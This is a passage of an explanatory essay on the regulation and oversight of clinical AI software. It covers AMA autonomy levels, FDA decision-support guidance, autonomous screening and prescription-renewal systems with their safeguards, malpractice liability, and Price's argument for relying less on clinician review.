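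The American Medical Association (AMA) has a classification for describing AI services in its billing codes. It is based on the work that the software does:

- **Assistive** software detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions.
- **Augmentative** software analyses or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful output.
- **Autonomous** software interprets data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time.

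A physician still has to interpret the results of assistive and augmentative software. In the AMA's sense, a radiologist who verifies a measured nodule and a surgeon who glances at a calculated risk both use augmentative software, so the term doesn't mean the same as "augmentation" in the four-role scheme.

The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. At the lowest, a physician has to act before anything happens to the patient. At the middle level, the physician gets an alert or another opportunity to override the software. At the highest, the software starts managing the patient, and a physician has to take the initiative to contest what it does. These levels roughly match the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. They don't account for reversibility, since a physician may have the right to contest a decision but no longer be able to repair the damage.

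### The FDA's guidance on decision support

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support addresses whether such software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify for the exemption, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, and support health professionals' decisions. It must also let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

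The FDA last revised the guidance in January 2026. The agency asks developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports it. Software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its recommendations independently. A stroke alert is therefore a medical device, while a program that suggests blood-pressure drugs from a patient's record may not be.

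The exemption treats a clinician's opportunity to review a recommendation as a substitute for regulatory review. The experiments described earlier give little support for this substitution, because clinicians missed many errors even when they had time to examine the case.

The guidance's preference for lists of options also looks doubtful. The 2022 version favoured lists over a single recommendation, partly because people might rely too much on a single answer. The 2026 version relaxes this preference where only one option is clinically appropriate. But in a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it headed a list of five diagnoses than when it was the only diagnosis shown, although that comparison involved only a few wrong answers.

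The guidance takes account of how urgent a decision is but not whether it can be reversed. A program that recommends removing an organ has to meet the same test of independent review as one that recommends a different tablet, as long as both leave the clinician enough time.

### Uses without a reviewer for each decision

Regulators have already allowed software to make some clinical decisions that no clinician reviews beforehand. Other safeguards do part of the reviewer's work:

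| Use | What the software does alone | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening, United States | Refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months | A trial in primary care; limits on which patients are eligible; rejection of poor images; a specialist examines patients with positive results |
| Normal chest X-rays, European Union | Reports a film as normal | A high confidence requirement; an audit on the hospital's past films; a supervised period before autonomous use |
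| Repeat prescriptions, Utah | Renews an existing prescription | Physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class; excluded drugs; referral of doubtful cases to a physician |

The FDA authorised the eye-screening system IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Its manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared competing products from Eyenuk and AEYE Health. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The study compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. The software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

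The software therefore misses about one in eight patients whose disease needs attention. This is more acceptable than it sounds because retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next annual screening gives another chance to find it, but only if the patient comes back. A clinic that dropped the human reviewer should therefore use some of the time saved to remind patients about their next appointment.

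ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received EU certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays by itself. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested such software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal films. The high confidence required for a normal report kept missed abnormalities rare, but it also meant that the software could have reported only 28% of the normal films, or about 8% of all the films. Because ChestLink is already on the market, under the Omnibus's rules on older systems Article 14 would apply to it in 2028 only if its design then changed significantly.

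Utah's programme is newer and still a pilot. In January 2026 the state announced a temporary agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. The AI renews only prescriptions for drugs that a clinician has already prescribed.

The early physician review can detect common errors but will probably miss rare ones. If the AI makes no mistakes in the first 250 renewals in a drug class, its error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (with one-sided 95% confidence). A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has only a 22% chance of appearing in those 250.

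Whether this is enough depends on how far the harm from an error can be reversed. With the illustrative values in the earlier review model, prior review was worthwhile above an error rate of 5.9% if the care team could recover 90% of the loss, and above 0.6% if the loss was permanent. If 250 renewals in a row were correct, that would rule out an error rate of 5.9%, but ruling out 0.6% would take about 500. Excluding the riskier drugs is therefore as important as the early review, and the state would still need to monitor later renewals for rare errors and faulty updates.

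### Developers' rules for general assistants

Developers of general-purpose AI assistants also publish rules for their models' behaviour, and these address reversibility more directly than most of the medical rules do. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both tell the models to take particular care with actions that are hard to undo and to favour checking with a person first.

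These rules are meant to shape a model's behaviour but can't guarantee it. They also don't specify which clinician should confirm an action, or how much time and information that clinician should have. In Liu and Liu's warfarin example, every step the agent took was reversible, so a rule requiring confirmation only before irreversible actions might never have made it stop for confirmation.

### Who answers for an error

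A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that she suffered harm, that the physician departed from the standard of care, and that this departure caused the harm. The standard of care is what a competent physician with similar training and resources would have done. Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues (2024), in *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*, consider who might be responsible when AI is involved. Their answers are hypothetical and do not come from decided cases:

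| What goes wrong | Who might be responsible |
|---|---|
| The software gives wrong advice | Its developers, possibly together with the organisation that bought it |
| The device breaks down | Its producer, possibly together with the organisation that bought it |
| A physician misinterprets an output or passively accepts a wrong one | The physician, the healthcare facility or both |
| A physician fails to use AI when it is available and needed | The physician, the healthcare facility or both |

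A software error that a physician accepts could involve both the first and third rows of the table. Suppose software wrongly marks a lung scar as cancer and a physician orders a biopsy that injures the patient. The developer may be responsible for the false mark, and the physician for accepting it without examining the scan properly. The hospital may share responsibility if it didn't train the physician. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it clearer that people can claim against a manufacturer for defective software, but it won't remove the physician's duty of care.

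Terranova and colleagues don't list mistaken overrides separately. Under the general test, a physician would not be liable just because an override turned out to be wrong. If only 12% of a system's sepsis alerts are correct, a competent colleague might well have dismissed the same alert. The patient would have a stronger case if the physician had dismissed it without looking at the chart.

A patient can claim only for harm, so a physician's liability for a mistaken override depends partly on whether the mistake can be reversed. If a radiologist rejects the software's correct mark and a second scan three months later finds the cancer in time for the same treatment, the patient may have little harm to claim for. If the cancer spread during the delay, the claim could be large. Physicians therefore have the most reason to defer to the software when a mistaken override would cause permanent harm,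 though their independent judgement may also matter most in these decisions.

The logs that make oversight possible may add to this pressure. If a physician wrongly overrides the software, the patient's lawyer can use them to show that the physician rejected correct advice. Brief reasons recorded at the time could protect the physician by showing what she knew. Terranova and colleagues warn that an AI used to assess a physician's conduct in hindsight might rely too heavily on guidelines and overlook the circumstances she faced.

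With autonomous software, no clinician accepts or rejects the output, so someone else has to be responsible for it. Digital Diagnostics has said it accepts liability for its eye-screening system's performance, and Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI. These arrangements give harmed patients someone to claim against and give the company a financial reason to reduce errors. A contract that left all liability with physicians would weaken that financial reason.

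### Price's case for relying less on clinicians

Price argues that regulators should plan for software that doesn't depend on constant supervision by clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the argument, clinicians' role is mostly corrective. They look for errors, adjust for the patient's situation and identify bias, but many know too little about AI, or have too little time, to do this well. Hospitals can test software locally, but smaller or poorly funded ones may lack the staff to do this and pass the work back to their clinicians.

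Information from developers may not help much either. Developers disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. A clinician can hardly correct for a bias without knowing which patients the developer left out.

For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and continued monitoring of the software. In the longer term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI as an independent tool that needs minimal oversight by clinicians and could work where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of its output. He thinks this could widen access to care and relieve clinicians.

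Testing software alone has the clear advantage that developers could no longer count on reviewers to correct errors that, in practice, reviewers would often miss. The eye-screening trial shows that such a test is possible for a narrow task with a reliable reference diagnosis. It would be much harder for decisions about withdrawing life support, where the error rate is hard to measure.

In Price's own example, an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. Software that passed central testing in a national trial could fail locally in the same way, and random audits would reveal this only after it had made decisions about some patients. A clinic may be able to call those patients back if the error concerned a repeat prescription, but even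 a weak reviewer may be worth keeping where an error could cause permanent harm.

Defenders of clinical oversight can also reply that Van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions would address many of the weaknesses Price describes. But a hospital that can't meet those conditions gains little by requiring a clinician's signature. It would do better to limit the software to uses it has tested without a reviewer, or to have clinicians make the decision themselves.
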